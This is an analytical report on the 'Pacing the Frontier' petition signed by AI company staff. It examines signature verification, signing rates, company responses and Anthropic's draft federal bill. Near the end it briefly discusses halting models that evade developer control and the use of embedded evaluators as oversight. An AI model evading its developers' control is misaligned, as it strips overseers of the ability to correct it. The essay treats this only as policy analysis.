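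*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) reports on a letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, with more than 1,000 unnamed signers. Such a letter can show that discontent is widespread only if readers trust whoever counted the signatures.

An anonymous signature can count as verified if the organisers checked the person's employment and then withheld the name. The 267 anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* may all have been verified this way, but outsiders cannot be sure without a published procedure. Even a verified anonymous signature is less informative than a named one, because "Anonymous, Google" could be a senior researcher who has seen unreleased models or a salesperson who has not.

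Anonymity also protects people less at a small company. The copy lists one anonymous signer from each of two AI startups, Imbue and humans&. An unnamed signer at Google could be any of a huge number of employees, but colleagues at a startup may be able to guess who signed, or may suspect the wrong person.

### "Roon" and other partial names

The 867 named signers include "Roon", the online name of an OpenAI employee with a large social media following. In a post that Zvi reproduced, he said he had signed with his real name but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

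The organisers therefore knew who he was, so his signature is better supported than the pseudonym suggests. Roon is also publicly known by that name, and his followers have years of his opinions to compare with the letter, which is more than they have for most signers who gave full names. Readers who have never heard of him learn only that someone at OpenAI signed, and may wonder why the 29th name on a serious statement is a nickname.

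His account also shows that the organisers edited at least one entry for effect. The edit was harmless, but it means a name on the list isn't always the one the signer typed.

Five other signers in the named group appear under a single word: Moye, Jones, Shu, Jun and Winston. An outsider would struggle to identify any of them. These five and Roon make up less than 1% of the named group, and the other 861 signers in it gave what looks like a full name. "Named" here means only that the entry isn't marked "Anonymous".

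### What an employer label covers

The copy's company totals count only exact label matches. The total of 62 for "Meta" therefore leaves out Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta, who appears under "Meta AI". OpenAI's 330 excludes Wojciech Zaremba, who appears under "OpenAI Foundation", and Google's 191 excludes Jasjeet Sekhon, who appears under "Google DeepMind". All three are among the first ten names on the list.

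Zhao and Sekhon clearly belong in their companies' totals. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, and Zvi counted him among its key figures, but he works at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He belongs in a count of people connected with OpenAI, but less obviously in a count of employees who build its systems.

The copy counts Ben Buchanan among Anthropic's 533 signers, although his title is "Consultant". Consultants usually work under a contract and may have other clients. They can know a great deal about a company, and may depend on it for income, without being employees. Calling all 533 "Anthropic employees" is slightly wrong, even though every entry is labelled accurately.

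The label "Google" causes more confusion, because Google is much larger than Google DeepMind, the division that builds its frontier models. One signer is a chief information security officer for media and entertainment at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software to other companies. Only a handful of the Google entries mention DeepMind, but some signers who don't mention it, including Nanda, certainly work there. Most of the software engineers listed only under "Google" could work at DeepMind or elsewhere in the company.

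Nolan's headline named DeepMind where the list mostly uses "Google". This makes the Google signers sound closer to frontier research than the list can show. The difference also affects signing rates, because dividing all the Google signatures by the number of DeepMind staff compares two different groups.

A few signers only loosely fit the phrase "employees of frontier AI companies" in the letter's heading. One is from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for openly released models. Microsoft and Amazon, where most jobs have little to do with training AI, have one signer each. These few matter little in a list of over a thousand people, but they show that the organisers were fairly relaxed about who qualified.

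Job titles can make signers seem more or less senior than they are. "Member of Technical Staff", the most common title on the list, covers people of very different seniority at Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader who judged by titles would underestimate Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who is listed only as "Member of Technical Staff", and Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher who is listed under "Anthropic" with no title.

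The signers also include people whose job titles don't involve building AI, such as recruiters, account executives, a lawyer at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta. Some of them may know a lot about how their companies make decisions, but headlines that call signers AI "developers" or "insiders" suggest more technical knowledge than these jobs imply.

The signers probably wrote most of the titles themselves, since the same job appears as "Software Engineer" in one place and "SWE" in another. Two Google entries end with "Google DeepMind, Google", perhaps because the form supplied only the company name and the signers added their division to the title. If signers did write their own titles, checking a work address would have confirmed the employer but not the title.

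A label also leaves out a signer's other jobs. Dawn Song's entry lists only her post at Meta, but The Decoder pointed out that she is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Having a career outside Meta might make it easier for her to speak freely.

Past employers can also cause confusion. The Hill described the signers of *A Right to Warn* as current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This was accurate because one of the two DeepMind signers had previously worked at Anthropic, but no signer worked there at the time. A quick reader could easily have concluded that the letter had support inside three labs.

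Even an accurate label can soon be out of date. Within a few months, Coxon and the three dismissed OpenAI researchers no longer worked for the companies listed beside their names.

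## What does the number of signatures say about staff opinion?

At launch, *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. To estimate staff opinion from these counts, you also need to know how many people could have signed and what share of those who agreed with the letter did. There are rough figures for how many people could have signed, but none for the share of supporters who did.

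### How the count grew

The list grew quickly for a few days and then almost stopped. Zvi and Willison give totals for the list, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives another, 1,273 signatures on 30 July.

| Date | Total signers | New signers per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 | – |
| 29 July | 1,224 | 90 |
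| 30 July | 1,273 | 49 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | 17 |

On 9 September, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" signers. Jasmine Wang later gave a figure of 1,386, only 62 more than the total on 2 August. In October, Korbak and colleagues reported 394 signers from OpenAI, 64 more than on the first day.

Staff don't seem to have become less worried over the same period. In mid-September, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that researchers at the four big companies were organising in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some were urging their executives to pause. If the number of signatures tracked opinion, it should have risen sharply around then. It probably tracked publicity and recruiting effort instead, both of which were greatest around the launch. By September, someone who wanted an actual pause also had less reason to sign a July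 text that asked only for tools. (The organisers may also have stopped accepting names at some point.)

### Signing rates

A company's signing rate is its number of signers divided by the number of staff who could have signed. The AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated rates for three companies on the evening of 28 July, and Zvi reproduced them.

| Company | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signing rate |
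|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Trask's signer counts are a little higher than those in the launch-day copy of the list, perhaps because people were still signing that evening. But Trask got his counts by searching the web page for each company's name, which double-counts anyone who signed and also left a comment. The error can't be large, because the copy's counts give almost the same rates (9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%).

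The staff numbers are less certain. LinkedIn relies on people to list their own employer, so it misses staff without a profile and includes some former employees and contractors. Still, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too wide for these errors to explain. OpenAI would match Anthropic's rate only if it had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure.

Google's signing rate depends mostly on which employees you count. Trask divided the number of signers from all of Google by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone, so 1.9% is best read as an upper limit for DeepMind. Dividing instead by the roughly 183,000 people employed at the end of 2024 by Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives 0.1%. A more recent headcount would hardly matter, since any total from 160,000 to 220,000 gives the same rounded rate.

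The same 199 signatures can produce a rate of 1.9% or 0.1%, depending on which employees are counted. The lower figure is correct for the whole company, but you can learn very little from it about AI researchers, because most Google employees work on things like advertising, search or cloud services, and many may never have seen the letter. The same would be true of a company-wide rate for Meta, which Trask did not give.

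### What a low rate can show

A signing rate combines two things that are easy to confuse: how many people agree, and how willing those people are to sign. If nobody signs a letter they disagree with, then

r = s × q

where r is the signing rate, s is the share of staff who agree with the letter, and q is the share of those supporters who sign it. Only r is known. A small r can mean that few people agree, or that many agree and few of them sign.

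OpenAI's 350 signatures fit all of these cases equally well:

| Share of staff who agree (s) | Supporters | Share of supporters who signed (q) | Supporters who didn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,473 | 3.3% | 10,123 |
| 60% | 6,284 | 5.6% | 5,934 |
| 15% | 1,571 | 22% | 1,221 |
| 3.3% | 350 | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, a clear majority of staff support the letter, while in the third a large majority don't. A journalist with only the list of names couldn't tell these two companies apart.

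Because q can't be more than 100%, s can't be less than r, the signing rate. So at least 3.3% of OpenAI's staff and 9.8% of Anthropic's supported the letter, if the LinkedIn figures are right. The signing rate doesn't put an upper limit on support. It would therefore be wrong to report that "only 3% of OpenAI staff" want tools for pacing AI, or that OpenAI's staff as a whole want them.

You can also use the formula to work out what share of supporters signed if a majority of staff supported the letter. That share would be less than one in five at Anthropic, one in 15 at OpenAI and one in 25 at Google DeepMind. Plenty of people who agree with a petition never sign it, especially if their boss might read the list, so majority support at Anthropic seems quite likely. Majority support at OpenAI is possible but would require supporters to have been more reluctant to sign, and the DeepMind numbers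 are too weak to support even a guess.

### What a high rate can show

A high signing rate is much more informative than a low one. If more than 90% of staff sign a letter freely, then more than 90% support it, whatever the others' reasons for not signing. Some staff letters reach very high rates, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

"Freely" is an important condition. When nearly everyone around you has signed, a missing name stands out, and some people will sign to avoid trouble. To allow for this, the formula needs another term:

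r = s × q + (1 − s) × p

Some employees may sign a letter they don't agree with. Suppose 90% of a company signs but only half the staff agree. Even if every supporter signed, at least four out of five of the others must have signed without agreeing. Social pressure would have to be extreme to produce that result. It could more easily turn 80% support into a 90% signing rate, so the signing rate is better evidence that a majority agreed than of how large that majority was.

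Insincere signatures also make the signature count less reliable as a minimum estimate of how many employees agree with a letter. A few Anthropic employees may have signed *Pacing the Frontier* because so many of their bosses had, and they thought it would help their careers. There's no sign that this was common, but less than a tenth of the company signed, so it wouldn't take many such people to make a noticeable difference.

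### Why people don't sign

A petition records only support, so its signatures don't distinguish employees who strongly oppose the letter from those who were away when it circulated.

Some non-signers must have disagreed. A few signers expressed serious reservations in their comments, which suggest what might have kept others from signing. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead in AI and not slow down while its competitors continue. He signed because he supports enforceable, international tools. A colleague with the same priorities but less faith in international agreements would probably have declined.

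Others may have been afraid to sign. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, and anyone who didn't trust the organisers with their identity would have stayed off the list. Jacob Coxon had signed under his own name. After he resigned, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. This is one man's account of the people he talked to, and he had just left in protest. If he is right, though, public statements understate how worried senior people are.

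Fear may also change from one letter to the next. According to Korbak et al., the October dismissals at OpenAI left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The dismissals can't explain why anyone didn't sign in July, but they could lower the signing rate of a later letter even if staff were just as worried or more so.

Other employees who didn't sign were never asked, or didn't care. These groups are probably large, since a company like OpenAI employs many people whose work has little to do with AI research policy. A recruiter or an accountant might support the letter if a friend explained it, and might otherwise never think about it. It would be a mistake to count such people as either opponents or silent supporters.

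Zvi noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was missing from the list. With no signatures, the minimum share of staff who agreed with the letter is zero, so we can't infer what they believed. They may have disagreed or been afraid to sign, or the letter may never have reached them. Less than seven weeks later, Musk endorsed Amodei's essay about slowing down with a post that read, in full, "Dario is right".

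### Who got asked

Before the launch, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the petition and sharing it with staff at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, which summarised a Bloomberg story. Google ended up with a lower signing rate than either OpenAI or Anthropic, which may partly reflect a later start or fewer people sharing the petition there.

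A petition that spreads by word of mouth mostly reaches friends and colleagues of people who have already signed. If the first signers are safety researchers, the next ones often will be too. The Decoder observed that safety researchers were well represented, and this is particularly clear among the Meta signers. The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 51 named signers under "Meta", of whom 42 gave a job title. Fourteen of those titles, a third, mention safety, security, alignment, integrity or preparedness. Far fewer than a third of all Meta employees can have such jobs, since the company mostly runs social networks.

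Signers who work on safety are well placed to judge the risks, so their over-representation is useful for some purposes. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose safety work, so their opinions are a poor guide to what an infrastructure engineer or a product manager thinks.

The same goes for seniority. As Zvi put it, "A lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed". A famous scientist's signature helps organisers more than an unknown engineer's, so they have good reason to spend more time asking for it. Famous signers also make it easier to recruit others. An engineer who sees that the chief scientist has signed learns that signing is unlikely to get her fired, and may take the letter more seriously. The first effect raises q and the second may raise s, but the number of signatures doesn't separate the two.

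People inside these networks can easily overestimate how widely their views are shared. The Irish Times reported that when Coxon went public, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". That may be true of everyone in the chat, but people who join a chat to discuss the dangers of AI aren't a random sample of Anthropic's staff.

### Belief or permission?

Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's. This would mean that support for the letter was about three times as common at Anthropic only if supporters at both companies were equally likely to sign. The same rates would also result if half the staff at each company agreed with the letter, but about 20% of supporters signed at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

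Staff at different companies probably differed both in what they believed and in how willing they were to sign. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and the company attracts people who share those concerns. But its staff also had the clearest permission to sign, because their chief executive had signed and the company publicly backed the letter. OpenAI supported the letter's aim, but Altman didn't sign. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Signing rates were higher at companies that supported the letter more openly.

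That pattern fits the idea that permission matters, but executives may have supported the letter because they knew their staff did. The ranking also matches where the petition circulated first, so any of the three explanations could account for it.

OpenAI's later numbers are a weak test of whether staff were waiting for their company's approval. The company declared its support on launch day, so anyone waiting for that could safely have signed afterwards. Between then and October, the number of OpenAI signatures rose by 19%, while the list as a whole grew by 22% up to Wang's figure. OpenAI's support therefore didn't lead to a rush of new signatures from its staff. Perhaps most of those who hadn't signed weren't waiting for permission, or perhaps staff had already guessed that the company wouldn't mind. Few people may also go back to sign a petition once it is out of the news.

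In the launch-day copy, 13 of Meta's 62 signers (21%) left a public comment, compared with 22 of Anthropic's 533 (4%). Meta had not supported the letter. Where signing is unusual, the signers are likely to be mainly people with strong feelings, who are also more likely to explain themselves. Signing was easier at Anthropic, so its list probably includes more people who mildly agreed. If so, a Meta signature reflects stronger conviction on average than an Anthropic one, a difference that comparing totals would miss.

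### Many opinions behind one request

Even a perfect measure of support would show only how many people backed the request for tools. In their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, signers' views range from a desire to slow down to doubt that pacing would work at all.

| Signer | How dangerous is the current pace? | What about slowing down? |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Deadly; he compares self-improving AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" | Necessary for survival, and only possible together |
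| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | New models raise the stakes every couple of weeks, and safety work may not keep up | The world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban, in the near future |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | Many frontier capabilities can be used for both good and harm | May already be justified, but the tools should not be "expansive or excessive" |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Not dangerous yet, though automated research could change that within a couple of years | A sensible option to have in reserve |
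| Danny Sawyer, Google | Doesn't say | Extremely difficult and possibly harmful, so better to plan it than improvise |

Unlike Hadfield, Achiam thought some pacing might be justified now, despite his doubts about the letter's premise. So you can't reliably infer signers' policy views from how worried they are.

The other comments are just as varied. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", though Sawyer clearly disagrees. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models, but still worried about attacks on hospitals. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected things to turn out well but wanted safety mechanisms in case they didn't. Alex Zhao of OpenAI saw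 an arms race with China as the larger threat, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China because it had shown interest in cooperating.

In the formula, s depends on exactly what people are supposed to agree with. The 3.3% floor at OpenAI applies to the letter's request. The floor is much lower for the claim that AI development should slow down now, because only a small minority of signers said so in the first day's comments.

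The comments aren't a representative sample of the signers either. Only five of the 70 comments (7%) were anonymous, compared with nearly a quarter of all signatures, so cautious people are under-represented. Meta employees accounted for about a fifth of the comments but only a twentieth of the signatures.

### Why a survey would be better

A survey of both signers and non-signers could measure staff opinion directly. There appears to be no published survey of staff at the frontier companies about pacing, though a company may have run one internally. The closest substitutes cover other groups or other questions.

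AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022. Fortune reports that the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But most machine learning researchers don't work at a frontier lab, and the respondents answered before ChatGPT's release or very close to it. Their estimates also don't show whether they would support a mechanism for slowing down.

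METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people about how they use AI tools at work and how much value they get from them (METR, 2026). It compared its survey with earlier ones that Anthropic had used. So at least one lab is willing to survey people about AI, and could presumably add a question about the pace of AI development.

A random survey of staff wouldn't need to be large. If 350 OpenAI employees answered honestly, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of what the whole staff thought. The 350 people who signed the petition show that at least 3.3% of staff supported it, but not how many more did. The difference comes entirely from how the two groups were chosen, since a random sample includes people who disagree, people who don't care and people who would never put their name on a list.

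The survey would need separate questions, such as whether governments should develop tools for pacing AI, whether companies should slow down this year, and whether the respondent had heard of the petition and decided not to sign. Answers to the third question would give an estimate of q, the missing number in the formula. Staff would also have to believe that their employer couldn't trace their answers, or the most nervous people would refuse to take part and the survey would have the same problem as the petition. An outside pollster would be more credible than the company's human resources department or a staff group that campaigns for safeguards, such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that The Irish Times described. Employees who dislike the campaign might ignore the group's questionnaire.

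## When does a signature amount to a company position?

Staff opinion doesn't commit a company, no matter how many employees share it. Almost everyone at OpenAI demanded Altman's return in November 2023, but only the board could reinstate him. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* therefore represents a company's position only if the signer had authority to speak for the company or the company later adopted that position.

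### From a name to a commitment

Between a private opinion and a company's obligation there are several steps, each with its own kind of authority.

| Who speaks | Authority to speak for the company | Usual channel | What it binds the company to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous employee | None | A signature without a name | Nothing |
| Named employee | None, unless the company has delegated it | A signature, a personal blog or a social media account | Nothing |
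| Executive | Usually limited to one area, such as research | A signature with a title, or an interview | Nothing, though the company may have to explain a disagreement |
| Chief executive | Broad, within limits that the board sets | A signature, an essay or an interview | Usually nothing enforceable, but people will expect the company to follow |
| The company, in an official statement | Full | Its website, its social media account or a spokesperson | Whatever the text promises, which may be nothing |
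| The company, in a binding policy or legal commitment | Full | A published policy, a contract or a settlement with a regulator | Specific actions |

Robert O'Callahan, a senior staff software engineer at Google, signed as a named employee. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, a post on his own blog, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he did so "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement". His account is the best evidence of why he signed, but he has no authority over what Google does.

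By contrast, Anthropic (2025) stated an official position on SB 53, a California bill on powerful AI systems, in a post on its website. The headline, "Anthropic is endorsing SB 53", made clear that the company itself was endorsing the bill. The post did not oblige Anthropic to do anything; its obligations came from the bill, once California had made it law.

The last row of the table combines contracts, which a court can enforce, with company policies, which the company can usually rewrite. In a list of complaints that Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Those commitments were much more specific than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*, but Anthropic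 could drop them when it chose.

The steps measure a statement's authority, and a more authoritative statement can easily have less substance. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, raised the possibility of a ban, while an official Google spokesperson could speak for the whole company and say only that it cares about safety.

### Why a title looks like authority

Outsiders can see employees' job titles and know that the company chose those titles, but they can't see who may speak for the company or on which subjects. When a company makes someone its chief scientist, readers reasonably assume that it trusts this person's judgment and that he or she wouldn't publicly contradict company policy without warning anyone.

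In business dealings, lawyers call this "apparent authority." Suppose a company privately forbids its purchasing manager to spend more than $10,000, and she orders $12,000 of equipment. A supplier who didn't know about the limit can usually hold the company to the order, because the company put her in a job where people normally place such orders. But nobody delivers anything in return for a signature on a petition, so there is no bargain to enforce. An executive who signs one creates an expectation, but the company can fail to meet it without breaking a contract.

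Readers can infer more from a signer's title when the letter's subject is part of the signer's job. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki should know how close the company is to automating its research. His signature is strong evidence that its research leaders take the prospect seriously, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI will ask Congress for. Dean Ball's title, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, sounds closer to policy, but he wrote about the letter in the first person and didn't claim to speak for the company. Some titles on the list are misleading, such as "Account Executive" at Anthropic, which is a sales job.

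On *Pacing the Frontier*, the notice about personal capacity appears above the comments and applies only to them, and the list of signatures has no similar notice. As a result, the comment by Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, is explicitly personal, but his signature, which gives the same name and title, has no such label.

The organisers probably left the disclaimer off the signatures because they thought the heading, which calls the signers employees, was enough, though they may have wanted the signatures to look like company support. The omission can't give signers authority they didn't already have, because a disclaimer only prevents an impression that readers might otherwise form. It matters most for Dario Amodei, because he normally speaks for Anthropic and nothing on the page marks his signature as private. It makes no difference for a software engineer, who doesn't normally speak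 for the company.

### How the four companies replied

| Company | Senior signers | Chief executive | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several co-founders | Dario Amodei signed | Supported the petition by name |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Sam Altman didn't sign, but spoke in favour of pacing | Supported work on tools for pacing, without mentioning the petition |
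| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist | Mark Zuckerberg criticised rivals' talk of "doom" the same day | Declined to comment |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, a vice-president for AI safety | Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called for an international standards body | Gave CNN no immediate reply; told other reporters that it was committed to safety |

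Anthropic is the simplest case because the company endorsed the petition itself, writing, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." By citing Amodei's signature in its own statement, Anthropic made clear that he had not signed only for himself. In its comment to CNN, which Gold quoted, the company welcomed agreement on tools to pace the frontier, "including the ability to slow it". The letter's request has no such phrase, so the company's comment was slightly blunter than the letter its staff signed.

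OpenAI's three-sentence statement mentions neither the letter nor the people who signed it. OpenAI wrote that at some future point AI progress may accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It then offered to help with "work led by the U.S. government" on tools that would make this possible, and named other labs and open-source developers as partners. Zvi reproduced the statement in full but wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The Next Web reported that both had "officially" endorsed it. The Washington Post also described them as endorsing it, according to the extract in skybrian's *OpenAI and Anthropic endorse call for government to "pace" AI progress*.

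OpenAI's statement is close in substance to the letter. But the signers asked the US government to support an international effort, while OpenAI described work that the US government would lead and left out the word "international". OpenAI also added the open-source community, which the signers hadn't mentioned. Neither change amounts to opposition. OpenAI released the statement in response to the letter, and its press office may have told reporters more than it published. The published words support saying that OpenAI backed the letter's aim, but not that it endorsed the letter.

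Editors described the same list of names differently in the headlines that The AI Daily Brief collected. The Information chose "OpenAI, Anthropic Endorse Letter", Bloomberg had "More Than 1,100 AI Workers", and NBC News had "Top scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic". A reader who saw only one would think that companies, workers or senior researchers had spoken. Bloomberg's wording is the safest because it is true of every name on the list.

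Disagreement is an unlikely explanation for Altman's missing signature on the July letter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that in June he and Pachocki had published a post on OpenAI's site proposing an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", and Pachocki signed the letter. Perhaps Altman thought that a chief executive's name would make a staff letter look like a company one, though Amodei, also a chief executive, did sign.

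Altman also acted on the subject in other ways. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he talked to the White House about building the tools, so that the government could use them later if it chose. Lobbying of this kind is better evidence of a company's position than a signature, since it involves asking someone with power to do something. Axios also reported that Altman said OpenAI "researchers" had helped to shape the letter. This is a reporter's paraphrase, but it makes it a little more likely that the "we" in his earlier remark about the wording meant staff and not lawyers.

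Both companies had taken positions before their employees did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had written the day before that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. Each company's July statement continues its June position, which helps explain why OpenAI put the government in charge, so the letter probably didn't change either company's position. The signers were asking Washington for something their employers had already said they wanted.

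The strongest support for the letter at Meta was an executive's signature. Declining to comment is neither support nor opposition, and a company might do it only to avoid contradicting its chief scientist. Zuckerberg, however, told the New York Times in July that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", and in September he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He has far more authority than Zhao to speak for Meta, so the best guess is that Meta as a company didn't share the letter's concerns. But it had not formally rejected the request for tools, and someone who sees no need for a slowdown could still accept having the means for one.

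Google's position is harder to determine. Its comment about developing AI safely would have suited almost any question about AI. Hassabis had called for an international body to set protocols for new models, and Stephanie Chan of Google, commenting on the letter, counted him among the AI leaders who supported the ability to slow down. That makes him sympathetic, but it doesn't commit Google, since DeepMind is only one of its divisions. Sekhon's title doesn't commit Google either, because he is chief strategy officer of DeepMind, not of the whole company.

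### A letter that companies did sign

The late July letter on open-weight models is an example of a letter signed by companies. Willison gives its title as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and lists organisations as its signers, including Nvidia, Amazon, Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter in his first ever tweet, but it was signed in Nvidia's name.

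The signers argued that attackers can breach closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Each signature on this letter is a company's, so Amazon's shows the company's position but not how many of its employees agreed. One Amazon employee signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that signature isn't evidence of the company's position.

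Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position three days later. It wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A company's absence from a list of signatories usually means little, and Anthropic's is informative only because the company explained it.

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Within about ten days, OpenAI had signed a letter defending those models. The Next Web described a "whiplash" in which the same companies argued for openness one week and restraint the next. That description fits OpenAI best. It is only partly fair to Meta, where the company favoured openness and some staff favoured restraint, and it is unfair to Anthropic, which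 never signed the first letter.

The two positions can be compatible, since someone might want today's open models to stay legal and also want tools for slowing automated research at the frontier. They conflict if open models reach the frontier, because no regulator can slow research done with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges this problem by promising to work "alongside" the open-source community, but the promise doesn't solve it.

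### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

In the autumn, companies' conduct began to provide better evidence than their statements. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) date a new phase in the debate to 12 September, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up.

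The essay's most concrete result was a pledge about embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic was already working with such evaluators, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In his weekly newsletter in December, Zvi wrote that OpenAI had announced it was allowing "at least some form" of them. His phrasing suggests OpenAI's version may be more limited. How much these evaluators can learn will depend on which systems they can access and whether they can publish their findings.

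Each company can let in evaluators on its own. An agreement between companies to slow down is legally riskier, because antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors agree to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned this problem when he announced his signature. A company that supports coordinated pacing in public but signs no agreement with its competitors may have a legitimate legal concern or may be using the law as a convenient excuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

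In a September policy statement, OpenAI also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that meant slower progress in capabilities. This is stronger than its July statement because stopping is now an option. But OpenAI promised only to advocate these approaches, so it could keep its promise while improving its own models as fast as before.

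### The draft bill

The strongest evidence of Anthropic's position is a draft federal bill that it shared with some congressional offices. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Politico obtained the text and that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft. A spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible". The bill is still an early draft and one of several competing proposals, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes.

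Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains how the government could stop a model under the draft:

1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would assess each frontier lab and its models. The lab could pay them, provided the pay didn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
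3. The department could not stop the model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to do so.
4. The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

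Wiblin adds that the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve the case, that the judge would not have to defer to the department's view, and that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. No other federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Anthropic had asked for something tougher in June. In the essay and framework summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also called for mandatory testing in four areas, including automated AI research. Automated AI research is the main subject of *Pacing the Frontier*, but it is not among the draft's grounds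 for stopping a model. A self-improving system might qualify as one that evades control, but by the time the danger was imminent, it could be too late to pace it.

There is a reasonable case for the weaker version. In a comment in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock argued that the powers to write rules and order emergency shutdowns are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit them. He thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions on auditors' access to information than a rival House bill but was weaker overall. Wiblin accepted that parts of the Trump administration were hostile to Anthropic, but replied that the company could have guarded against this by letting state attorneys general go to the same court. His suggestion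 seems right, because it would keep the judge as a check without relying on one official in Washington.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, wrote the company's reply, which Zvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. He added that some ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. He promised clearer language about the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its models. Wiblin noted that this would still not let a state stop a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled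 the matter better, and attributed the problem to communication.

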